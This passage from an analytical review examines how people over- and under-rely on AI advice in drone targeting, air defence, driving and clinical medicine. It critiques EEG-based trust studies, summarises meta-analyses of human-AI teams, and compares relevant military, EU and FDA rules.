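The classifier was a support vector machine, an algorithm that fits a boundary between two groups of examples. For each person, it learned to distinguish the EEG of right decisions from that of wrong ones, using a recording from 0.2 seconds before the coloured marker appeared to 0.8 seconds after. A team vote needs an answer of "target" or "non-target", and Baker and colleagues do not explain how they converted a prediction of "right" or "wrong" into one. If they reversed a person's answer whenever the classifier predicted a mistake, the supposedly EEG-only vote still depended on which button the person had pressed.

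If the classifier was trained to recognise targets directly, it could have relied on the marker's colour, because red and blue can produce different responses in the visual parts of the brain. When the cue is wrong, every target is blue and every non-target is red. A classifier trained only on those trials could learn that blue means "target" and score well without picking up anything about the object. One trained on all trials together would more likely learn that red means "target", which is usually true, and would then do badly when the cue was wrong. Colour alone therefore cannot explain the 68.3% unless the training treated wrong cues separately, and the published methods do not make clear whether it did.

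The marker colour also weakens the paper's explanation of why EEG worked. Brain responses to targets and non-targets still differed when people followed a wrong cue, and Baker and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex had recognised the object correctly. But the difference could equally be a response to blue versus red markers. It also appeared in people who resisted the cue, so the button press is an unlikely cause, but colour remains possible. The right-cue trials could settle the matter. The targets are red in those trials, so the difference would reverse direction if the brain was responding to colour, but not if it was responding to the object.

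The classifier's results may also be inflated because, after training it, Baker and colleagues applied it to all of the person's trials, apparently including its training trials. They had balanced the training set between right and wrong decisions, and since wrong decisions were much rarer, the set probably contained most of them. About 62% of the mistakes at night came when the AI was wrong, so any memorising would have inflated the results most on those trials, where the classifier seemed most useful.

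The results gave little support to the theory behind the project either. Baker and colleagues had expected frontal theta to be among the best predictors in the harder condition, but the classifier relied mostly on voltages towards the back and sides of the head about 0.27 seconds after the marker appeared.

### Fast and slow advice

In May 2026 the same group published a second study, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*. All blocks now simulated night, and the AI was either fast or slow. The results below are for trials with a wrong cue:

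| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the coloured cue | None | 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| Accuracy of the AI | 78% | 90% |
| Average individual score | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Team score without EEG | 74.2% (eight people) | 85.9% (four people) |
| Team score with EEG | 81.8% (eight people) | 92.8% (four people) |
| Wrong cues in 150 trials | about 33 | about 15 |

If the scores cover all the wrong cues, EEG helped the average team get about two or three more objects right in the fast condition and one more in the slow condition. Teams of eight using the slow AI could not improve because they reportedly scored 100% without EEG.

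That perfect score is hard to reconcile with the individual results. If eight people are each right 61% of the time and err independently, a majority vote will be right about 73% of the time. Giving more weight to quick answers could help, because someone who answers before a delayed cue appears cannot be misled by it. But a rise from 61% to 100% would require nearly every wrong answer to carry very little weight, unless the team scores cover only easier trials.

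Baker and colleagues used software to select trials for the classifier. For each person, it chose the part of the session (early, middle or late) and the limit on reaction time that best separated the brain signals. Choosing the best of many options makes a classifier look better than it is. If a classifier guessed at random on 15 separate sets of 50 trials, its best score would average about 62%. The sets in the drone study overlapped, which would reduce the effect, but many were smaller, which would increase it. The classifier was at least tested on trials held out of its training, an improvement on the first study, but Baker and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the session part and time limit.

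The experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and accuracy, because the fast AI was also the less accurate one. People who notice that an AI often errs should follow it less, but participants followed the less accurate AI more. Its speed is therefore a plausible reason, though only an experiment with all four combinations of speed and accuracy could measure the effect of speed.

The slow condition provides better evidence on the colour problem. The EEG recording ended 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, before it took on a colour, so the classifier could not have relied on colour. It was still right on 75.8% of individual answers. But the recording also ended too early to contain the "cognitive conflict" that Baker and colleagues say the late cue caused. At most, it reflects what the person saw before any advice arrived.

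A much simpler way to capture that is to have people answer before they see the cue. Most laboratory studies of reliance already do this, and a team could vote on its members' unaided first answers. Neither drone paper compares EEG with first answers. Asking for a first answer takes a second or two, which may be too long in an emergency, but the slow AI took about as long to give its advice.

The second study may not be an independent test of the first. Its description of the participants is identical to the first study's, down to the average age of 24.2, and its procedure section still includes easy daytime blocks, which the second study did not have. It is unclear from the papers whether the same people took part in both. Other researchers can request the data, but only under an agreement acceptable to the defence laboratory.

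### Estimating trust from brain signals

Other researchers use EEG to estimate how much a person trusts a machine. In *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, Hopko and Mehta (2021) reviewed eleven brain-imaging studies, most of which used EEG. In studies that compared reliable with unreliable machines, activity over the front and centre of the scalp was typically stronger with the unreliable machines, which people trusted less. But the samples were small, and studies that used investment or quiz games found effects in partly different areas. Hopko and Mehta warn that the signals may reflect only a machine's reliability, not trust in general.

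In one of the reviewed experiments, *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018), people watched algorithms perform a flanker task, which involves reporting the direction of a central arrow and ignoring the arrows beside it. The algorithms were right either 60% or 90% of the time. When an algorithm made a mistake, the observers' brains produced a response called the error positivity, which researchers associate with noticing an error. This response was larger for the more reliable algorithm and in people who trusted the algorithm more.

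*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, using letters instead of arrows. Participants showed the usual error-related negativity after their own mistakes but not after the model's. The model's mistakes produced an error positivity, but its size was unrelated to the model's reliability or to participants' trust. A later response was larger when the more reliable model erred, but surprise at a rare error would explain this at least as well as trust would.

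Stites and colleagues calculated 12 correlations between brain responses and trust ratings, and only one was significant (r = −0.49, p = 0.032). The published p-value appears to be corrected for two tests. Correcting for all 12 would raise it to about 0.19, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Participants watched the model but never had to act on its output, so the study could not link any brain signal to reliance.

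### Two models of changing trust

Some newer studies measure trust from moment to moment. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) had ten students supervise a simulated robot arm on a space station. The arm placed objects with either 90% or 30% accuracy, and the students moved a slider whenever their trust changed.

Bales and colleagues tested whether measures of how different parts of the brain work together predict trust better than the strength of brain rhythms does. They counted two electrodes as connected when the timing difference between their signals stayed nearly constant for 0.4 seconds. They then described the network these connections formed, for example by how tightly its electrodes clustered. For all ten students, measures from a network over the front and centre of the head predicted trust better than rhythm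 strength did, though the improvement was very small for some.

The models may predict trust less accurately on new data. Each student's model used 30 measures chosen from 170, and one student reported trust only 66 times, which left about two reports per measure for training. Bales and colleagues also split the reports between training and testing at random, so two reports made moments apart, with nearly the same trust and brain activity, could be used one for training and the other for testing. It would be fairer to train each model on the first part of the session and test it on the last.

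Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, tested a model that takes account of how trust develops over time. Ten people used four automated systems to look for troop movements in simulated satellite data, and rated their trust every 30 seconds. The systems differed in reliability and in how naturally they explained their decisions. A neural network compressed 372 EEG measurements into two numbers, which the model treated as evidence of a hidden state *x* that changes according to

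$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t.$$

The matrix *A* determines how much of the state carries over to the next moment, and *w* is random change. Another network converted the state into an estimate of trust. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings, compared with 0.49 for a simpler model that also tracked change over time and 0.36 for one that did not. Their average error was 0.123 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for the simpler time-based model, a difference that could be due to chance.

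The design allows another explanation for part of the correlation. Each person used one system per day, and the model was trained and tested on different trials from the same days. EEG varies from day to day with cap position and sleep quality. The model could therefore have learned to identify the day from the EEG and predict the person's usual trust in that day's system. Comparing it with a model given only the day would show how much the EEG adds.

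### Is it trust, and would it help?

Trust tends to fall as workload rises, and Hopko and Mehta advise researchers to control for workload when looking for signs of trust. An unreliable machine gives people more to check and correct, so a signal that rises when trust falls may only show that they are working harder. Neither space-related study separated trust from workload, which would require tasks that pair a reliable machine with heavy work and an unreliable one with light work.

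Moving a slider also takes planning and hand movement, and both affect EEG. This matters most in the study by Bales and colleagues, whose participants chose when to report.

Even an accurate estimate of trust would predict reliance poorly. In the experiment on explanations described at the start, people's questionnaire answers about trust correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI. If EEG has a correlation of 0.60 with reported trust, and is linked to behaviour only through that trust, its correlation with behaviour would be about 0.26, which accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in how often people follow advice. EEG also would not show whether the advice was right, and a fall in trust is appropriate when the machine has begun to fail.

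No study has shown that these trust models transfer to new people or tasks. Bales et al. and Qin et al. trained and tested a separate model for each participant. A new user would have to provide many trust ratings before the system could work, and might have to provide more for a different task.

None of these experiments used EEG to improve a decision while someone was making it, although the title of Bales and colleagues' paper includes "real-time". For their reported results, Qin and colleagues used later recordings to refine earlier estimates. A live system could not do this, but they also describe a version that would use only past data.

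Rare errors would also be a problem for a live system, because false alarms could far outnumber true ones. Suppose an operator wrongly accepts an AI's advice in 20 of 1,000 decisions, and an EEG monitor flags 70% of those cases but also 30% of the other decisions. It would raise 14 true alarms and 294 false ones. With fewer than one alarm in 20 justified, operators would soon have good reason to ignore the monitor.

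### Drone operators, drivers and clinicians

Drone operators are the most promising users of brain monitoring. They sit at a screen, images can appear at known moments, and an employer could spend time calibrating the system to each person. But each session in the drone experiments lasted about two and a half hours, and the researchers excluded three of the 20 people they recruited because of poor recordings or technical problems. In the second study, they used only 16 of the 32 electrodes to avoid interference from the face and eyes, and had to remove signals caused by the headset pressing on the electrodes. Participants did not steer the drone, which would have added movement and another task.

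Driving is much harder to monitor with EEG. Drivers turn their heads, talk and blink, and each of these can produce electrical signals larger than the brain's. Bales and colleagues discarded all frequencies below 9.5 Hz because of blinks, even though their participants were sitting at a screen. This removed the theta band and part of the alpha band. Supervising a car also involves long periods in which nothing happens. Error-related negativity is timed from an action, so a driver's failure to brake gives no point from which to measure it.

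The strongest argument for EEG in cars is that a rise in posterior alpha might reveal when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. A camera may rate that driver as attentive. To be useful, the signal would have to predict missed hazards in real traffic better than cheaper measures do, without hours of calibration first. None of the studies described here tested whether it does.

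Among clinicians, radiologists are the most likely candidates for brain monitoring because they sit still and look at images. But their eyes move constantly across a scan, and hospitals can already test what they notice by showing them past cases with known answers. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert may be walking, talking or examining another patient. Stites and colleagues worked under much easier conditions, with people sitting and watching letters on a screen, and still had to discard an average of 21.5% of trials, and 76.7% for one participant, because of movement and other interference.

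EEG also raises a more serious privacy problem than most workplace monitoring, because people cannot choose whether their brain responds to an error the way they can choose what to write in a questionnaire. Recordings may also contain signs of tiredness or of a condition such as epilepsy, which an employer could use for purposes unrelated to AI advice. A system calibrated to one person has to keep data about that person. Processing the signals on the device and deleting the raw recording would limit the risk, as would barring employers from using the results to discipline staff.

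Baker and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between an operator's brain activity and the team's decision could trigger a prompt to think again, which leaves the decision with people. But their simulated teams counted the classifier's reading as a vote, so an operator could press "non-target" while a reading of their own brain helped to make the team's answer "target". Armed forces would have to settle who is responsible for such a decision before using the method with real weapons.

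## What the three settings share and where they differ

People over-rely and under-rely on AI advisers in defence, driving and medicine, but the work differs so much that a remedy tested in one setting may fail in another. The table compares six kinds of adviser. Where nobody has published a general error rate, it gives the nearest available figure.

| Adviser | Time to decide | How often it errs | When the user learns of an error | Who is harmed | Direction of miscalibration | Strength of evidence |
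|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, which classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire | About a minute | Unknown; reportedly hundreds of false tracks in the 2003 war | Soon after firing | Friendly aircrew, or troops hit by a real missile | Over-reliance, then distrust in one battery | Detailed on two shootdowns, weak on how common such errors are |
| Maven, which finds and ranks targets | Minutes in practice, though fixed sites allow days | About 40% of objects misidentified in 2024, fewer since | Days later, or never | Civilians | Over-reliance on old data; over-reliance on AI disputed | Weak, mostly unnamed officials |
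| Partial driving automation | Seconds | Rarely per mile; rate unpublished | At once, if a crash or near miss follows | Drivers, passengers and other road users | Mostly over-reliance; some drivers switch lane-keeping off | Good on how crashes happen, weak on crash rates |
| AI that reads scans | Minutes | Blood-clot software misses about 12% of clots and flags 14% of healthy scans | Days to years later, or never | Patients | Both | Strong: a large randomised trial and many experiments |
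| Sepsis alerts | Minutes, amid other work | About seven in eight patients flagged at one hospital did not have sepsis | Hours or days later, often unclear | Patients | Apparent under-reliance, some of it sensible | Moderate: randomised trials with mixed results |
| Diagnostic chatbots | Minutes | An expert panel did not endorse 8% of the alerts it reviewed in Kenya | Days later, or never | Patients | Over-reliance on planted errors, under-reliance in Kenyan clinics | Moderate: randomised trials, many on written cases |

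Drivers can die from their own over-reliance, yet they over-rely too, so personal risk is not enough to keep people checking.

Whether people over-rely or under-rely on an AI adviser seems to depend partly on what happens if they do nothing. A car keeps steering and a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires, so doing nothing means following the system. A sepsis alert or a chatbot's warning has no effect until a clinician acts on it, so doing nothing means ignoring it. Over-reliance is the main problem with the systems that act unless someone intervenes, and under-reliance is the main problem with those that need someone to act. Six cases that differ in many other ways cannot prove this explanation, but it would account for the contrast better than a general tendency to trust or distrust machines.

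### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

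People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed one study that used the same procedure for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have scored higher by always following it. If the AI's errors were independent of people's, someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

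The comparison is slightly biased against combinations, because the higher of two measured scores tends to overstate true accuracy. If a person and an AI are both truly right 75% of the time, and each measured score has a standard error of three points, the higher score will average nearly 77%. A combination that is also right 75% of the time will then appear less accurate. This could explain small losses when the person and the AI were about equally accurate, but not large losses when the AI was clearly better.

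In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier review, and found a similar pattern for generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's score alone, and the researchers checked only a small part of the agents' work. Even so, people with AI evidently still fall short of the better of the two, despite better models.

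Dividing the work may help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies may have differed in other ways too. Another option is to give people the cases where the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested 122 such questions, of which the AI had answered only 46 correctly. Its suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 and by 5.3 points on the rest, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People therefore benefited from the suggestions even though most were wrong and people adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

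More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review gave advice to a person who made the final decision. This arrangement is much closer to a radiologist's work than to a driver's, so the review's averages are of little use for understanding how people supervise a car.

### Reliable systems get less checking

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists mismatched trust among the most pervasive risks in five areas of work. But similar errors can have different causes, so four problems that the settings may share need separate tests. One is that people check a system less when it is usually right, and then miss its rare errors.

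*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. Human-factors specialists had generally thought that automation bias arose only when people had several tasks at once. The review also found it in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify. *Black Box Warning* cites an example from practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. As a result, one in ten patients received unnecessary drugs.

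According to a passage quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera also found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the changes in accuracy may have kept people alert, regardless of the average accuracy. A study that varied the system's reliability, cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, provides better evidence. People caught more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

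A visible failure can prompt people to start checking an AI's work again, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people reviewed an AI agent's work, some of which contained defects that produced no warning. Immediately after an obvious failure, they resolved 12 of 24 of these defects. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the pattern suggestive.

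A more accurate system can be safer even if people check it less. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and people catch 60, while another makes ten errors in the same number of cases and people catch two. The second system's users catch a much smaller share of its errors, but only eight get through, compared with 40 for the first.

Greater volume can reverse that advantage. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. A military that uses better targeting software to strike many more targets could likewise make more mistakes in total. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

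There is good evidence of this first problem with advisers that rarely fail, including driving automation and some scan-reading software. The problem does not explain how staff respond to sepsis alerts, which are wrong so often that staff have reason to doubt them.

### People seldom learn whether the advice was right

A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI warning may learn about the cancer only two years later, or never. A doctor who gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert may not find out whether the patient needed them, because the treatment changes what happens next. Planners of an air strike may have no reliable account of who was in the building.

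Participants in most experiments don't get this information either. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. A typical study had 30 cases, one session and no practice. Human–AI combinations tended to do better than the better partner alone when participants got feedback (*g* = 0.12) and worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.17), but the evidence for a difference between the two conditions was tentative.

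The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may be more useful when people can find out which ones were misleading. However, only 24 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may also have had easier tasks or more motivated participants.

People's own confidence is a poor substitute for feedback. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. Their confidence rose with the chatbot even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

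Knowing an adviser's average accuracy does not always prevent under-reliance either. Participants in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. Those whom the experiment had made more concerned about their image followed it 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time.

Driving fits this second problem less well, because drivers see at once when the car swerves. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people use a simulated Level 3 system, which allowed them to watch videos. During one drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. This clear feedback did not produce lasting caution. Drivers watched the road more only while the fault lasted, and their trust later recovered fully.

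Lack of feedback is mainly a problem in medicine and targeting. In driving, the larger problem is that people experience too few failures to learn from.

### One system can mislead many people

Hospitals and armed forces often ask a second person to check important decisions. This helps less if both people have seen the same wrong advice.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and each reviewer misses half of the AI's errors but makes no other mistakes. Each reviewer is then wrong in 5% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers would both be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But their mistakes all occur in the same 10% of cases, so both are wrong in 2.5%, ten times as many. The second reviewer still halves the number of errors, but safety planners who assumed the mistakes were unrelated would badly overestimate the protection.

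People can share a bias even without an AI adviser. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), groups that labelled images usually made fewer errors than individuals. But when only 10% of the images contained a target, groups missed more targets than individuals did, because the average person missed more than half of them. If five people each independently have a 60% chance of missing a target, a majority will miss it 68% of the time.

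Difficult cases also lead different people to make the same errors. Jain and colleagues had people fact-check sentences without AI help, with an average of 5.5 people per sentence. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. If errors had been independent, a majority vote of five people would have been right about 90% of the time.

There is less direct evidence on teams that see the same AI advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a review, cited in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, that over-reliance affects teams as well as individuals. In the British drone experiment, simulated teams of eight deciding by majority vote did no better than pairs when the AI's cue was wrong. Patriot batteries grew more confident as they saw one another's false tracks.

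Groups do much better when their members make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. This supports combining separate judgments, but it does not show that a second doctor who has already read the AI's answer would add the same benefit.

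One advantage of a shared fault is that a report from one user can help protect all the others. The Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, but the Army did not make good use of its experience. This third problem occurs wherever many people use one system, though how serious it is depends on whether they can check the advice against something else.

### Responsibility without the means to check

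People who are responsible for a decision may have little power to improve it. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) notes the criticism that supervisors of automated weapons may lack real control because they do not know enough about the situation or how the system produced its information. Patriot crews had about a minute to decide, and the officers who planned to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had written the report.

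Reminding people of their responsibility may not make them check more. In *Check the box!*, 93 people used software to help select job applicants. On average, those warned that the system could make errors spent 74 seconds on one set of detailed information, those told that they were responsible for the decision spent 55 seconds, and the control group spent 48 seconds. The times varied widely within each group, but a specific warning about errors seems more useful than a general reminder of responsibility.

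Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that having a person oversee a machine can create a false sense of security. Her example is the F/A-18's catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they do. Pilots remain responsible and watch the launch closely, but intervening would usually make it more dangerous.

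Responsibility can also lie with whoever decides how much error is acceptable. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong. They say Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, slower reviews alone would not have changed those levels.

This problem is clearest in air defence and on busy hospital wards. It is less general than the others, because a radiologist often has the scan and time to study it. The planners of the Minab strike also could have postponed it. A driver has enough information if they watch the road, but the car's design may make it hard to keep watching.

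### Differences that limit what one setting can teach another

A driver supervises continuously, whereas a radiologist judges one case at a time. Many of the most promising methods in medicine depend on cases being separate. A hospital can send uncertain scans to a second doctor, hide the AI's answer until the radiologist has given one, or test staff on old images. None of these would help a driver whose car has just begun to steer towards a barrier. A warning after five seconds of looking away makes sense in a car but not in radiology, where looking away from the screen isn't dangerous.

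A commander also faces an adversary who may try to deceive the adviser. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed jamming, false signals and decoys among the possible causes of failure. An enemy can choose the cases a system handles worst. Suppose software finds 95% of missile launchers in tests and misses only those under one type of netting. If the enemy discovers this and covers every launcher with that netting, the software will find none, despite scoring 95% in tests.

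An enemy could also exploit people's reactions by setting off repeated false alarms before a real attack, so that the crew might learn to ignore the system. None of the military cases described earlier involved such deception, so they offer little evidence about how crews would respond to it.

Military systems also have fewer chances to learn. Balis and O'Neill point out that civilian AI can draw on constant examples from ordinary life, while armed forces meet their adversaries only occasionally. A hospital can check how well an adviser performed on last month's patients, but a missile crew may have to rely on exercises in which no real enemy interferes.

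### What the rules ask of people

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires evidence that a weapon works under realistic conditions. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot or, as War on the Rocks notes, ban any type of autonomous weapon.

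A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A rule about weapons may still not cover software like Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not fire on them.

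The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI covers military AI more broadly and is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The declaration asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias. Training is sensible, but the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still made more mistakes when given faulty advice.

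Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places more of the duty on designers. Providers of high-risk AI must make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and cars fall largely under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 directly concerns only the medical setting. The duty does not yet apply to AI in regulated medical devices. The 2024 Act set August 2027 as the starting date for these devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

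American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In its 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that automation bias increases when there is too little time to consider other information, and treated sepsis alarms as devices. The FDA relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026, but the requirement for independent review comes from the law.

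Of the four rules, the FDA's test comes closest to addressing the problem of people being held responsible without the means to check the advice they receive. But a clinician who can review the basis for advice may still not do so. The UN's driving rules are more specific about behaviour and limit how long a driver can look away, though a driver can comply with them without noticing a hazard. None of the four rules sets a minimum share of the adviser's errors that people must catch.
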